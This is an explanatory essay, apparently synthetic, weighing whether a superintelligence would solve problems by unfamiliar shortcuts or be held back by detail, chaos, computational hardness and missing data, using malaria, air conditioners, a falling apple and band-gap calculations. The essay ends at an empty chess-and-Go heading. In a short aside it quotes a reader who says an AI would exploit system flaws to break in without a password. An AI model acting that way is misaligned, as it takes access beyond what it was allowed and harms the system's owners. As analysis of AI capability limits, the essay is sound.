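# Would a superintelligence solve the world's problems by ingenious new means, or is the world too complex for that?

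## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking but obeys the same physical laws. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often suppose that it would solve problems people have failed to solve, but they disagree about how. Some expect it to use methods that no human would have thought of. Others expect it to do much the same things people already do, only better and faster, because they think real problems consist of a huge mass of detail that cleverness cannot remove.

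Malaria, for example, kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and mosquitoes carry the parasite from one person to the next. Suppose several governments asked a superintelligence to end it. It might think for a week and then recommend something no malaria researcher has considered, which would stop transmission everywhere even if people did it in only a few places. Or it might use the bed nets, insecticides, blood tests and drugs that health workers use now. It would keep track of which houses have torn nets, which clinic will run out of tests in March and which road floods, and it would send somebody to deal with each problem, for years, until no cases remained.

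Two properties distinguish these pictures. An unfamiliar solution is one that competent people would not have proposed, or would not have expected to work if told of it. A shortcut is a method that reaches the goal without handling most of the detail in the problem. The two often occur together, since a brilliant idea often saves work, but a solution can have one property without the other. Unfamiliarity depends on what people know and expect at a given date, while whether a shortcut exists depends on the problem itself. Draining a marsh is a very old method, but it is a shortcut because it removes the water where mosquitoes breed without anyone having to find out which insects carry the parasite. A wholly new type of vaccine could be unfamiliar and still leave nearly all the work to do, if laboratories had to adapt it to each local strain and nurses had to keep it cold and inject it into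 every child.

The dispute involves two claims. The novelty claim is that solutions far better than ours must be unfamiliar. Its defenders argue, roughly, that a mind able to search more of the possible strategies will find good ones that people have missed. The detail claim is that a complex world leaves any agent, however intelligent, with most of the detail still to handle. Someone who expects an ingenious cure for malaria accepts the novelty claim and rejects the detail claim, while someone who expects a flawless campaign of nets and drugs does the reverse. A person can also consistently accept both or reject both. If a machine surprises the experts, that supports the novelty claim but doesn't count against the detail claim unless the machine also avoided the work of handling the detail.

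### Intelligence and power

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from making scientific discoveries to judging wisely and dealing with other people. Bostrom's definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They accomplish things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. The exclusion matters here because a campaign against malaria that consists of familiar steps looks much like the work of a very large and very well-run organisation.

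A superintelligence would be smarter than everyone, but it would not win at everything. A careful child could hold it to a draw at noughts and crosses. Some critics doubt the concept itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute treats AI as a "normal technology" like electricity.

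A more specific objection is that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* doesn't justify the step from intelligence to power, meaning the ability to change the world. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) argued this in his review of the book, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in physical power. Davis replied that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. Bostrom had also likened the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but little control over the lives of mice. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to virtually eliminate natural pandemics, asteroid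 impacts and supervolcanoes, which Davis took as a sign that he believed it would be almost omnipotent.

Davis was also unimpressed by speed, arguing that it only saves time. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can do anything B can do, but its owner has to wait ten times as long.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, replied in 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The paper denies that Bostrom claimed omnipotence, and points out that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power has plain limits. It also gives a reason to distrust the elephant comparison. The advantages Bostrom had in mind, such as faster hardware and the ability to copy or edit a mind, are hard for evolution to produce, so their absence among animals is weak evidence about what those advantages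 would do. On speed, it replies that saving time is exactly the ability at issue. Transistors already switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. A mind that thought a million times faster than a human would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day.

The arithmetic is roughly right (a million hours is 114 years), and for most practical purposes it answers Davis's point, since nobody with malaria can wait a century for an answer that a faster machine would give within the hour. But MIRI describes those 115 years as years of intellectual progress, which is a larger claim, because a century of human science includes a lot of waiting for things to happen in the world. If a malaria vaccine needs a two-year trial to show whether vaccinated children stay well, the trial still takes two years for the fast mind, which would experience them as two million.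 MIRI concedes in a footnote that when a discovery depends on first building a huge particle accelerator, the resources for the accelerator may limit progress more than the speed of thought does. The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve problems without experiments and work. So Davis is still right on a narrower point, that how much power a gain in intelligence brings depends on the task, and in particular on how much of the task is thinking.

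### Five meanings of complexity

People who say that the world is too complex for a clever solution may be referring to any of at least five difficulties, and a more intelligent mind would handle some of them better than others.

They may mean irreducible detail, that is, facts about a system that no shorter general theory implies, so that somebody must learn or handle each one separately. John Salvatier (2017), in *Reality has a surprising amount of detail*, gives the example of building a staircase. The carpenter has to drill guide holes before putting in the screws. A screw that went in badly needs a new hole an inch or so away, because it will go into the old one the same way again. Screws longer than two inches come up through the board, where somebody will step on them. Salvatier finds detail of this kind almost everywhere, and the economist Robin Hanson expects it to make up most of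 the difficulty in real systems. Not every detail is irreducible, though. A clever beginner could work out the right length of screw from the thickness of the board, but nothing the beginner knows implies how far the walls of a particular old house lean, so somebody has to measure them.

Chaos, by contrast, is the growth of tiny differences in a system's starting state into large differences later, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict the system. If two children drop sticks side by side from a bridge into a fast stream, a minute later one stick may be in the reeds and the other far downstream. The laws that govern the water are known and fit on a page, but Crutchfield and Feldman (2001) point out in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* that knowing the equations of such a system does little to remove the unpredictability.

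Computational hardness, which Crutchfield and Feldman list as a separate source of apparent randomness, is the growth in the number of computing steps a problem needs as the problem gets larger. It may limit even a solver who has all the facts. A couple planning a wedding can know how well each pair of guests gets on and still be unable to find the best order to seat them along a table. Ten guests can be seated in about 3.6 million orders, and twenty in about 2.4 billion billion. The problem is hard because, for every known method that guarantees the best order, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of guests. A large number of possible orders is not enough to make a problem hard, since twenty names can be arranged in just as many ways and anyone can put them in alphabetical order.

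Some critics infer from such results that AI will never do much better than people at practical tasks. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* rejects this inference, partly because small advantages in intelligence can bring disproportionately large gains. *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that the theorems mostly describe solutions that work for every case of a problem, as the problem grows without limit. Both seem right about the wedding, because a good seating plan is enough for the pleasant evening the couple want, and good plans are much easier to find than the best one.

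Knowledge may also be spread among many people. In a school, the cook knows which oven runs hot, the caretaker knows which gate sticks, and the secretary knows which parents never read letters. A new head teacher, however intelligent, knows none of these simple facts on the first morning. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, note that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each sector or even each organisation. Privacy is a further obstacle, whatever the learner's ability, because the people who hold the knowledge may not want to share it.

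The last meaning is entanglement of causes, where influences run in several directions and observation alone does not show what an intervention would do. A man who sleeps badly drinks more coffee, and the coffee makes him sleep badly. A diary of his coffee and sleep would show that the two are related, but not how much better he would sleep if he gave up coffee. The same difficulty affected an expensive tool that the health-records company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do because they suspect sepsis. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms.

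### Returns to intelligence in prediction

Several of these difficulties limit prediction, and some critics treat that as a limit on intelligence. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* contrasts Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that a fast leap in machine intelligence is possible, with writers who think a complex environment limits what any mind can foresee. The question is about returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a mind achieves in a given task when it becomes more intelligent. Information theory gives a simple formal description of these returns for prediction.

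Let X be everything a predictor has observed and Y what it wants to predict. The entropy H(Y) measures its uncertainty about Y in bits. To calculate it, multiply the probability p of each possible outcome by log₂(1/p) and add up the results; one toss of a fair coin comes to one bit. Then

H(Y) = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y).

H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains however well the predictor uses its observations. The mutual information, I(X; Y), is the part that it could predict. The equation leaves out the memory needed to store the relevant facts about X and the computing needed to turn them into a forecast. Greater intelligence can help a predictor meet those needs, but it cannot lower H(Y | X), which falls only if the predictor observes something new.

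Crutchfield and Feldman put the uncertainty of a fair coin at one bit per toss, and knowing the past tosses does not reduce it. A superintelligence that calls heads or tails will therefore be right half the time, like anybody else.

They contrast the coin with a sequence that repeats the block 1010111011101110 for ever. Once a predictor knows the block, it needs only to keep track of which of the 16 positions comes next, which takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits of memory. It has to see at most twelve symbols to find its place, and can then predict every later symbol with certainty. A less intelligent observer, who notices only that 11 of every 16 symbols are ones, will guess "one" each time and be right 69 per cent of the time. To that observer the sequence seems to contain about 0.9 bits of randomness per symbol, nearly as much as a coin. More intelligence greatly improves prediction here until the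 predictor spots the pattern, but can't improve it further because the predictions are then already perfect.

In other cases the returns exist but are poor. Suppose someone tosses a hundred fair coins, counts the heads, and then tosses one more coin whose chance of heads equals the fraction of heads in the first hundred. Storing the count takes about 4.4 bits on average. Knowing it lowers the uncertainty about the last toss from 1 bit to about 0.993 bits, and raises the share of correct guesses from 50 per cent to about 54 per cent.

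An encrypted message behaves differently again. Suppose that a program encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret 256-bit key, and prints a million bits of output. Anyone who knows the program and has unlimited computing power faces at most 256 bits of uncertainty, because only the key is unknown. For an observer with limited computing power, the output is in practice as unpredictable as a million coin tosses. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They consider programs that stretch a short key into a long sequence that no feasible test can distinguish from chance. Modern cryptography rests on the conjecture that such programs exist. The paper shows that their output has almost the largest possible entropy for any observer whose computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

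Speed alone hardly helps with such a message. A million is about 2²⁰, so for a mind that tries keys a million times faster, the task is like searching for a 236-bit key instead of a 256-bit one, which still leaves about 10⁷¹ keys to try. But a flaw in the cipher or a glimpse of the key on a slip of paper could reveal the whole sequence at once.

The five kinds of complexity create different problems. Chaos increases the uncertainty that remains after any measurement of limited precision, irreducible detail increases the amount to observe and remember, and computational hardness increases the computation required. When knowledge is scattered, X is in other people's heads. Entangled causes can make I(X; Y) large in the records but much smaller in use, as with the antibiotics in the sepsis tool.

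These points concern prediction, which is different from control. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in the magazine Reason, argues that a model that could run experiments would forecast the weather better than one that could not, but still would not control it. People also often control an outcome without predicting it. A roof keeps people dry even if neither they nor its builder can predict when it will rain. The roof is a shortcut in the sense defined above, so a limit on prediction does not by itself establish the detail claim.

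## Thought experiments: the air conditioner and the falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, supports the novelty claim with an example about keeping a house cool. Someone in the tenth century, asked to guess how people would do this a thousand years later, would understand the problem and might suggest building the house somewhere cooler or leading a stream through the living room. They would not suggest an air conditioner, in which a motor compresses a gas and so heats it. The gas flows through a coil outside the house, loses heat to the outdoor air and turns into a liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into an indoor coil, where the low pressure makes it evaporate. It becomes much colder than the room and takes up heat from it.

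A tenth-century builder with an exact blueprint of an air conditioner would have seen a box of bent tubes, and would have had no reason to expect cold air from it until somebody explained how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity turns a motor. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article in an online reference work on AI safety, uses the same example but sets it in the eleventh century. It applies the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" to an agent that knows facts we don't, and can use them to build strategies that we would not recognise in advance as successful. These strategies are an extreme kind of unfamiliar solution, because even an expert who has read the full description doesn't expect them to work.

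A surprising method is not, by itself, evidence of a better one, because a program may surprise people merely by searching among options that they find hard to handle, even if it does worse than they do overall. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about AI doing something unexpected fit this description.

The air conditioner example shows that new knowledge can help solve a problem, but not that a more intelligent mind could get that knowledge just by thinking. People in the tenth century had the same brains as people in the twentieth but lacked their knowledge. Yudkowsky points this out himself and thinks it helps his case, because if knowledge alone made such a difference between two groups of humans, a mind that was also far more intelligent should make a bigger one. But the knowledge behind the air conditioner came from some three hundred years of work with air pumps, thermometers and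 batteries.

The air conditioner is also a shortcut, at least for the householder, who can cool a house without studying where the sun comes in or which wall holds the heat. Much of the detailed work is done elsewhere, by the people who make the compressor, run the power station and repair leaks. A tenth-century builder given the blueprint and a full course in physics would still have had no motor and no electricity supply.

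### Rich domains

Yudkowsky's more general argument concerns rich domains, which are fields of action that meet two conditions. The possible strategies are too numerous and too irregularly arranged for us to find the best ones by searching, and we know of no rule that easily sets an absolute limit on what somebody could achieve. Noughts and crosses on paper meets neither condition, since a careful child can force a draw. A real game between two people in a room is a richer domain, because a player can also annoy the opponent, offer them sweets to lose, or change a mark on the paper when they look away.

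He proposes that almost all real-world domains are rich, or may be for all we know, because most things in the world affect many other things. He commits only to a weaker claim, that we should assign at least a one-in-three chance to a superintelligence having strategies beyond our grasp. He makes an exception for a superintelligence whose options are as narrow as those of a machine that only reports which mathematical statements follow from a standard set of axioms.

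Yudkowsky lists arguments on both sides. One argument in favour is that some domains are complicated and only partly understood, such as human psychology, where the tricks people have already found for influencing each other were often surprising when they came to light. Another is that people in every earlier century would have failed to foresee the methods of later ones, and it would be odd if we were the first to know the complete laws of the universe. On the other side, some domains seem to be well understood. Chemists know the rules of chemical reactions very precisely, and how those rules follow from the behaviour of atoms, so they can be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The Fermi paradox, the absence of any sign of other civilisations in a very large and old universe, is weaker evidence of the same kind. If some undiscovered law allowed travel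 faster than light, it would be harder to explain why no other civilisation has reached us.

The argument from known physics is strongest where a law limits the result whatever the method, as in cooling a house. When the room is at 25°C and the air outside is at 35°C, a machine that pumps heat from one to the other can move at most about 30 units of heat for each unit of work. (The limit is the indoor temperature divided by the temperature difference, both in kelvins, or 298/10.) Good air conditioners move about four, so a superintelligence could improve on them several times over but not a thousand times. But this limit applies only if the heat goes into the outdoor air. Without violating thermodynamics, engineers have made roof coatings that use no power and stay a few degrees cooler than the surrounding air in full sunshine, because they radiate heat through the atmosphere into the cold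 of space.

Entanglement gives a clever agent opportunities like this. In another example, an experiment used an evolutionary program, which varies designs at random and keeps the better ones, to connect transistors into an oscillator. An oscillator is a circuit that produces a regular beat. One of the winning circuits worked as a radio, picking up a regular signal from nearby computers instead of generating its own. No engineer would have proposed this, because none would have counted the computers in the room as components.

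But the same connections can do harm. Nobody knew that the radio circuit depended on a computer, and the circuit presumably would have failed if somebody had switched the computer off. Cooling machines had a worse problem. For decades many of them ran on chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers liked because they don't burn or poison people. In 1974 two chemists worked out that these gases drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. The more things an action affects, the more ways there are to reach a goal and the more consequences somebody has to check. A superintelligence might well have foreseen the damage to the ozone layer, but only if it knew how chlorine reacts with ozone, which chemists had learned in laboratories. So the richness of the real world supports both the novelty claim and the detail claim.

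### Three frames of a falling apple

If the best solutions depend on unknown laws, a superintelligence has to learn the laws first. Yudkowsky thinks it would need very little evidence. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night, stars across the galaxy begin to change in brightness, timed so that one change reaches Earth each second. The changes stop after about a month and a half. They have delivered about 4.2 million bits of information, which seem to form a grid. Physicists and cryptographers study it for ten years before a second grid arrives. The new grid fits one of their two leading theories, that the grids are pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space. By the fifth grid, they can predict almost exactly what they will see. The senders are slow and not very bright, and thousands of years later they are still trying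 to teach humanity their word for "rock".

The moral of the story is that people make very poor use of their data. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, by "the third frame of a falling apple". The machine would consider the theory seriously, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He adds that it might even guess the theory from the first frame, if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

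He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data, since one more bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. But he thinks this limit is far above anything people have achieved. He measures it by Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of reasoning that needs unlimited computing power. The method covers every hypothesis that a computer program could express, and each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's starting probability. A law that takes 1,000 more bits to write down than its rival therefore starts at a disadvantage of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to one. In principle, 1,000 perfectly informative bits could make this up, and an ordinary photograph contains millions of bits.

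titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, published a long reply in 2023. It grants that the first pictures would teach the machine a great deal. Suppose the apple turns slightly between two frames. The patterns near its middle move further than those near its edge, some patterns vanish on one side and new ones appear on the other, and nothing of the kind happens outside the red area. A clever observer could conclude that the red area is a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame could show that the object is speeding up.

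Once the machine knows that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, a twenty-first frame adds almost nothing to the first twenty. The number of bits in a picture is a poor guide to how much it shows, since a 400-megapixel camera captures no more than a toy one when both have their lens caps on.

titotal then argues that the footage would count against Newton's theory of gravity, let alone Einstein's. Newton's theory implies that all masses attract each other, but two falling apples don't move towards each other in any way that a webcam could detect. Two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, with no other forces, each would move a little over a nanometre, or about a dozen times the width of a hydrogen atom. (titotal's own figure is roughly ten times smaller, apparently through a slip in dividing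 by the apple's mass, but nothing turns on it.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and a case to keep out the wind.

A machine that had seen only the apple would also have simpler explanations to choose from. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. To prefer Newton's explanation, the machine would have to assume that an object outside the picture was about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in it, with its centre millions of times further away. It also could not tell whether the force weakened with the square of the distance, with the cube, or not at all.

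A short calculation shows how far general relativity is out of reach. Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and the apple starts to fall at the first frame. The third frame comes 1/15 of a second later, when the apple has fallen

½gt² = ½ × 9.8 × (1/15)² ≈ 0.022 metres.

Near the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's theory by a fraction of about

gR/c² = 9.8 × 6.4 × 10⁶ / (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

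where R is the radius of the Earth and c is the speed of light. The two theories therefore disagree about the apple's position by about 0.022 × 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, which is about a seventh of the width of a hydrogen atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, that is less than one fifty-millionth of a pixel.

Even this is too generous, because a fixed correction of that size would look exactly like very slightly stronger gravity. Effects that depend on the apple's speed would be more distinctive, but they are tiny. By the third frame the apple is moving at about 0.65 metres a second, and (v/c)² is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, so these effects shift the apple by about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, less than a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton.

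Bayes' rule turns this into a statement about evidence. For general relativity (E), Newton's theory (N) and the footage (D),

P(E | D) / P(N | D) = [P(D | E) / P(D | N)] × [P(E) / P(N)].

Both theories predict the same pixels, so the first factor on the right is 1. Watching the apple therefore doesn't change the machine's odds between the two theories, however many millions of bits the footage contains. The footage is evidence on other questions, such as whether there are solid objects, but its mutual information with the question of which theory is correct is practically zero.

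The machine could therefore favour general relativity only for its simplicity, and readers argued about this on LessWrong, the forum where titotal first posted the reply. One suggested that general relativity might be as simple as Newton's theory, or simpler, for a mind as familiar with curved geometry as we are with flat geometry. Einstein's equations fit on one line. titotal answered that anyone simulating a falling apple would program neither theory, and would just make the apple accelerate at a constant rate. The reader objected that this confused how short a law is with how much computation it takes to apply. That objection seems right, but the reader declined to defend the claim about three frames. titotal conceded that general relativity was the simplest explanation for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light, but pointed out that a machine with three pictures would not know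 it.

Other readers suggested that shadows and highlights might reveal the third dimension in a single frame, and that the colours might reveal the spectrum of the light source, which was one of the clues that led people to quantum theory. titotal replied that a webcam records only three numbers at each point, the total light passing through a red, a green and a blue filter, and that nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from those. Someone else noted that, besides the laws of physics, the machine must guess that there is a camera, on a planet of a certain size, where apples grow, and that all this takes many more bits to describe than the laws do.

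titotal had also played a trick on the readers. The apple and the grass in the illustrations were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity. A machine that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that it was looking at. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, another reply to Yudkowsky, agrees that endlessly many possible universes fit three frames, and adds that knowledge has to be built up in sequence, so that a mind can skip steps only by reusing what somebody has already learned.

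Yudkowsky's sentence is probably true if it means only that a superintelligence would think of general relativity. Bernhard Riemann worked out the necessary geometry decades before physicists had a use for it, and a superintelligence might work through all such theories. titotal's accelerating spaceship is close to Einstein's starting idea, that a person in a closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration. But a list of possible theories is of little use to someone who has to build something. A thousand possible laws relating pressure to temperature would not have helped the tenth-century builder much without a way to find out which was true.

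### Einstein and the eclipse

Einstein's own work is a better example for Yudkowsky than the apple. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), cites general relativity as a case where thinking replaced testing. Einstein arrived at the theory from very few observations. Its famous test came in May 1919, when British astronomers photographed the stars around the sun during a total eclipse and found that the sun's gravity had bent their light. According to the supplement, waiting for this test did not delay science, because the theory had already explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. Scientists gave that explanation less credit because the data were older than the theory. The supplement argues that people discount older data because they are prone to hindsight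 and wishful thinking, and treats this rule as a crutch that a better reasoner would not need.

This is a fair point about the eclipse. Scientists are right to distrust theories adjusted to fit old data, but Einstein had not adjusted general relativity to fit Mercury's orbit. A reasoner who could see this did not need to wait for the 1919 observations to believe the theory.

The data were few, but they were hard to collect. Mercury's closest point to the sun moves round by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. That is roughly a hundredth of a degree, and astronomers found it only by comparing telescope records that covered many decades. Starlight passing the edge of the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, or about a two-thousandth of a degree. Einstein needed only a few facts because other people had already sorted through a great many. He also started from the laws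 of electricity and magnetism, which summarised a century of experiments, and from careful measurements showing that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate.

Einstein also made mistakes when he reasoned without a test. In 1911, before he had finished general relativity, he predicted that starlight would bend about half as much as it actually does. A 1914 eclipse expedition would have checked that prediction if the war had not stopped it. He corrected the figure in 1915 by further thought, with no new observation of starlight, so the episode is evidence both that reasoning can go wrong and that more reasoning can correct it.

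If Anyone Builds It also mentions quicker tests. A civilisation with satellites could have checked the theory in less than a day by looking at the satellites' clocks, which run at a different rate in orbit. But this test is quick only for a civilisation that already has rockets. The supplement's other ways to reduce the number of experiments matter mostly in fields such as medicine.

The two sides disagree less here than they did about the apple. titotal accepts that an AI with the same experimental results as human physicists could have found the laws much faster. A real superintelligence would start with the whole scientific literature, which probably contains important facts that people have failed to notice, but is much less likely to contain the answer to a question if no one has made any relevant measurements.

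### When the laws are known: the band gap

In a sequel, titotal pointed out that an AI with internet access would not need to deduce general relativity, since it could read about it on Wikipedia. It could also look up every physical law that matters in daily life. A superintelligence might therefore find its equivalent of the air conditioner without new laws, by working out unnoticed consequences of the old ones. The sequel tests this idea on a problem from titotal's own field.

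In many solids there is a range of energies that no electron can have. Physicists call the width of this range the band gap. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb, and transistors depend on it. A red LED needs a gap of about 1.9 electronvolts (eV) and a green one about 2.3 eV. The question is whether a machine, given the atoms in a crystal and their arrangement, can calculate the gap to within one per cent.

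In principle it only has to solve the Schrödinger equation, which physicists have known for a century. But electrons repel each other, so where one electron is likely to be depends on where all the others are. The solution, called the wavefunction, therefore has to give a number for every possible combination of positions. If we divide space into 10 steps in each direction, there are 10³ = 1,000 places. One electron then requires 1,000 numbers, and each additional electron multiplies the total by 1,000. One unit of table salt, with a sodium atom and a chlorine atom, has 28 electrons and requires 1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ numbers. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could store the solution, let alone calculate it.

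Physicists get round this with density functional theory (DFT), developed in the 1960s. It replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, which is the average concentration of electrons at each point in space. On the same grid, the density takes only 1,000 numbers, whether there are two electrons or 28. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes DFT as an exact reformulation of the problem with one unknown part, the exchange-correlation functional. This is a rule that takes the density and returns the energy due to the complicated ways in which electrons avoid each other. The same rule holds for every molecule and material, but nobody knows what it is, so people use approximations, and there are now hundreds of them. The simplest treats the electrons around each point as if they were part of a gas of uniform density.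 With such approximations, the amount of computation grows only as N³.

DFT is a shortcut because it reaches a useful answer using almost none of the 10⁸⁴ numbers. It was also unfamiliar, since few physicists before the 1960s would have expected the density alone to be enough. As with the wedding seating plan, a good answer is much easier to find than the exact one.

For band gaps, though, the approximations are not good enough. The uniform soup often gives a gap of half the true size or less. A better method, known as GW, calculates how the other electrons respond when one electron is added or removed, but its cost grows as N⁴. The sequel works out what this means for a computer with 128 processor cores that needs one minute for the simple method with 100 electrons:

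| Electrons | Simple DFT (N³) | GW (N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even the full version of GW was wrong by 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. titotal concluded that no known method could guarantee accuracy to within one per cent for an arbitrary material.

Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, using several million processor hours to compare four versions of GW with measured gaps. The most elaborate version was off by about 0.3 eV on average, or at best 21 per cent of the measured value. They had to limit it to crystals with at most six atoms in the repeating unit, and even then it produced results for only 101 of 171 materials.

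Readers of the sequel doubted that a superintelligence would face the same limits. One asked whether physicists, left alone for a century, would still be using GW, and thought that a clever theorist could invent an approximation just for diamond. Another pointed to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The exact equations for a protein are just as hopeless to solve, yet AlphaFold far surpassed earlier methods by learning from a large collection of known structures. titotal replied that success on one problem is weak evidence of how difficult another is, and that most specialists did not expect machine learning to do the same for band gaps. In the sequel, titotal had written that machine learning might improve the unknown part of DFT, but that it mostly made calculations faster, not more accurate.

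### What machine learning has changed

Since then, researchers have used machine learning on almost every part of this problem, mainly reducing the computation required. Takano, Kotani and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Model for Predicting QSGW Band Gaps*, ran a computationally demanding version of GW on 1,516 materials and trained a model to predict its results from a much faster DFT calculation. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *mlGW*, used a model to predict GW energies for a much larger system, a silicon particle with 30,115 atoms and 109,768 electrons included in the calculation. An ordinary GW calculation of that size would take more than 200 million years by the rule behind titotal's table. The largest step reported in *mlGW*, calculating the electron states, took about 20,000 core-hours, or less than a week on the same 128 cores.

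That comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because better algorithms had already made GW calculations possible for tens of thousands of atoms on the largest supercomputers. The model also learned from GW calculations, so it can at best match their accuracy, and its training crystals contained only six chemical elements. Still, the problem evidently did not require the 19,000 years in the table, which applied to only one way of doing the calculation.

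Others have tried to get closer to the measured values. In *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*, Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict the error of a quick DFT calculation from a material's composition and structure. On 132 materials, some of which had been in the training data, the correction reduced the average error from 1.13 eV to 0.41 eV. GW had an error of 0.28 eV on the same materials but took at least a thousand times as much computation. For materials the network had not seen, the error was nearer 0.48 eV. An error of 0.4 eV is still the difference between a red LED and a green one. The method is also unreliable for materials with very wide gaps, such as magnesium oxide.

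Learning the unknown part of DFT is the more ambitious approach. Luise and colleagues, at Microsoft, trained a neural network called Skala on about 400,000 energy differences, mostly from very accurate but slow calculations on small molecules. On a standard set of chemical problems, its error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, while reliable predictions of laboratory results need an error of about 1. That is still lower than the error of the best widely used formulas in the next class, which need more computation, and Skala's computing time grows only as N³. In *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026) applied Skala to solids, although it had been trained only on atoms and molecules. Its predictions for the band gaps of 15 materials had an average error of 0.43 eV, about as good as those of the more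 computationally demanding formulas, but it predicted crystals with their atoms too close together.

So the reader who mentioned AlphaFold was right that machine learning would matter here, and titotal was right that it would bring more speed than accuracy. Accuracy to within one per cent is no closer than it was. How the improvement came about also bears on the detail claim. Carvalho and colleagues found that they could not add a fixed amount to every calculated gap, because the error varies too much from one material to the next. Their network worked because it learned many small regularities from hundreds of measured materials, and it did better with 752 carefully checked materials than with a noisier collection of 3,619. It used no new principle, and someone had to measure each material. A superintelligence might still discover the exact functional, or something nearly as good, which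 would be the kind of shortcut the novelty claim predicts, but nobody has shown whether a usable one exists.

Even a perfect calculation would describe only a perfect crystal. The band gap of a real lump of silicon also depends on its purity, its temperature and whether it is a crystal at all, so somebody has to examine the lump. Carvalho and colleagues collected repeated measurements for 249 materials, and the published values for a material typically scattered by about 0.1 eV. The typical gap in their data is 2.2 eV, so the measurements themselves disagree by more than the one per cent that titotal asked for.

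The sequel illustrates this kind of ignorance with a password. An AI chats with an employee for a week and then has one attempt to guess the employee's password. It can improve its odds a good deal, since people prefer passwords with words in them and the chat shows which languages this person speaks. But suppose the AI finds a note saying that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. The family adopted the cat after its previous owner had named it. Nothing in the chat is related to the name a stranger gave a kitten twenty years earlier, so greater intelligence would not help the AI guess it from the chat.

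One reader replied that an AI would not bother to guess the password, because computer systems are full of flaws and it would look for a way in that didn't need one. Another reader had tried to guess about ten passwords in their life and got two right on the first try. titotal agreed that breaking in was the better plan, but objected to the form of the first reply. If every proof that a plan is impossible is answered by saying that a cleverer mind would think of another plan, no evidence could ever count against the claim. The first reader and titotal both have a point. As the roof coatings show, a limit on one method doesn't rule out reaching the goal by another, but anyone who says there is another way in still has to give some reason to believe it.

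Much practical work doesn't need an exact answer. Engineers looking for a new solar-cell material can use a rough calculation to discard most of several thousand candidates, a better one to discard most of the rest, and then make the few that remain. Calculations that need less computing time let them search far more widely and may lead them to a material nobody would have thought of. But this screening is still imprecise. Of 73 materials whose measured band gaps lie in the best range for solar cells, between 1.0 and 1.5 eV, the corrected calculations of Carvalho and colleagues placed only 31 in that range. Luise and colleagues report that computer searches of this kind often send too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

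## Chess and Go: how superhuman players win

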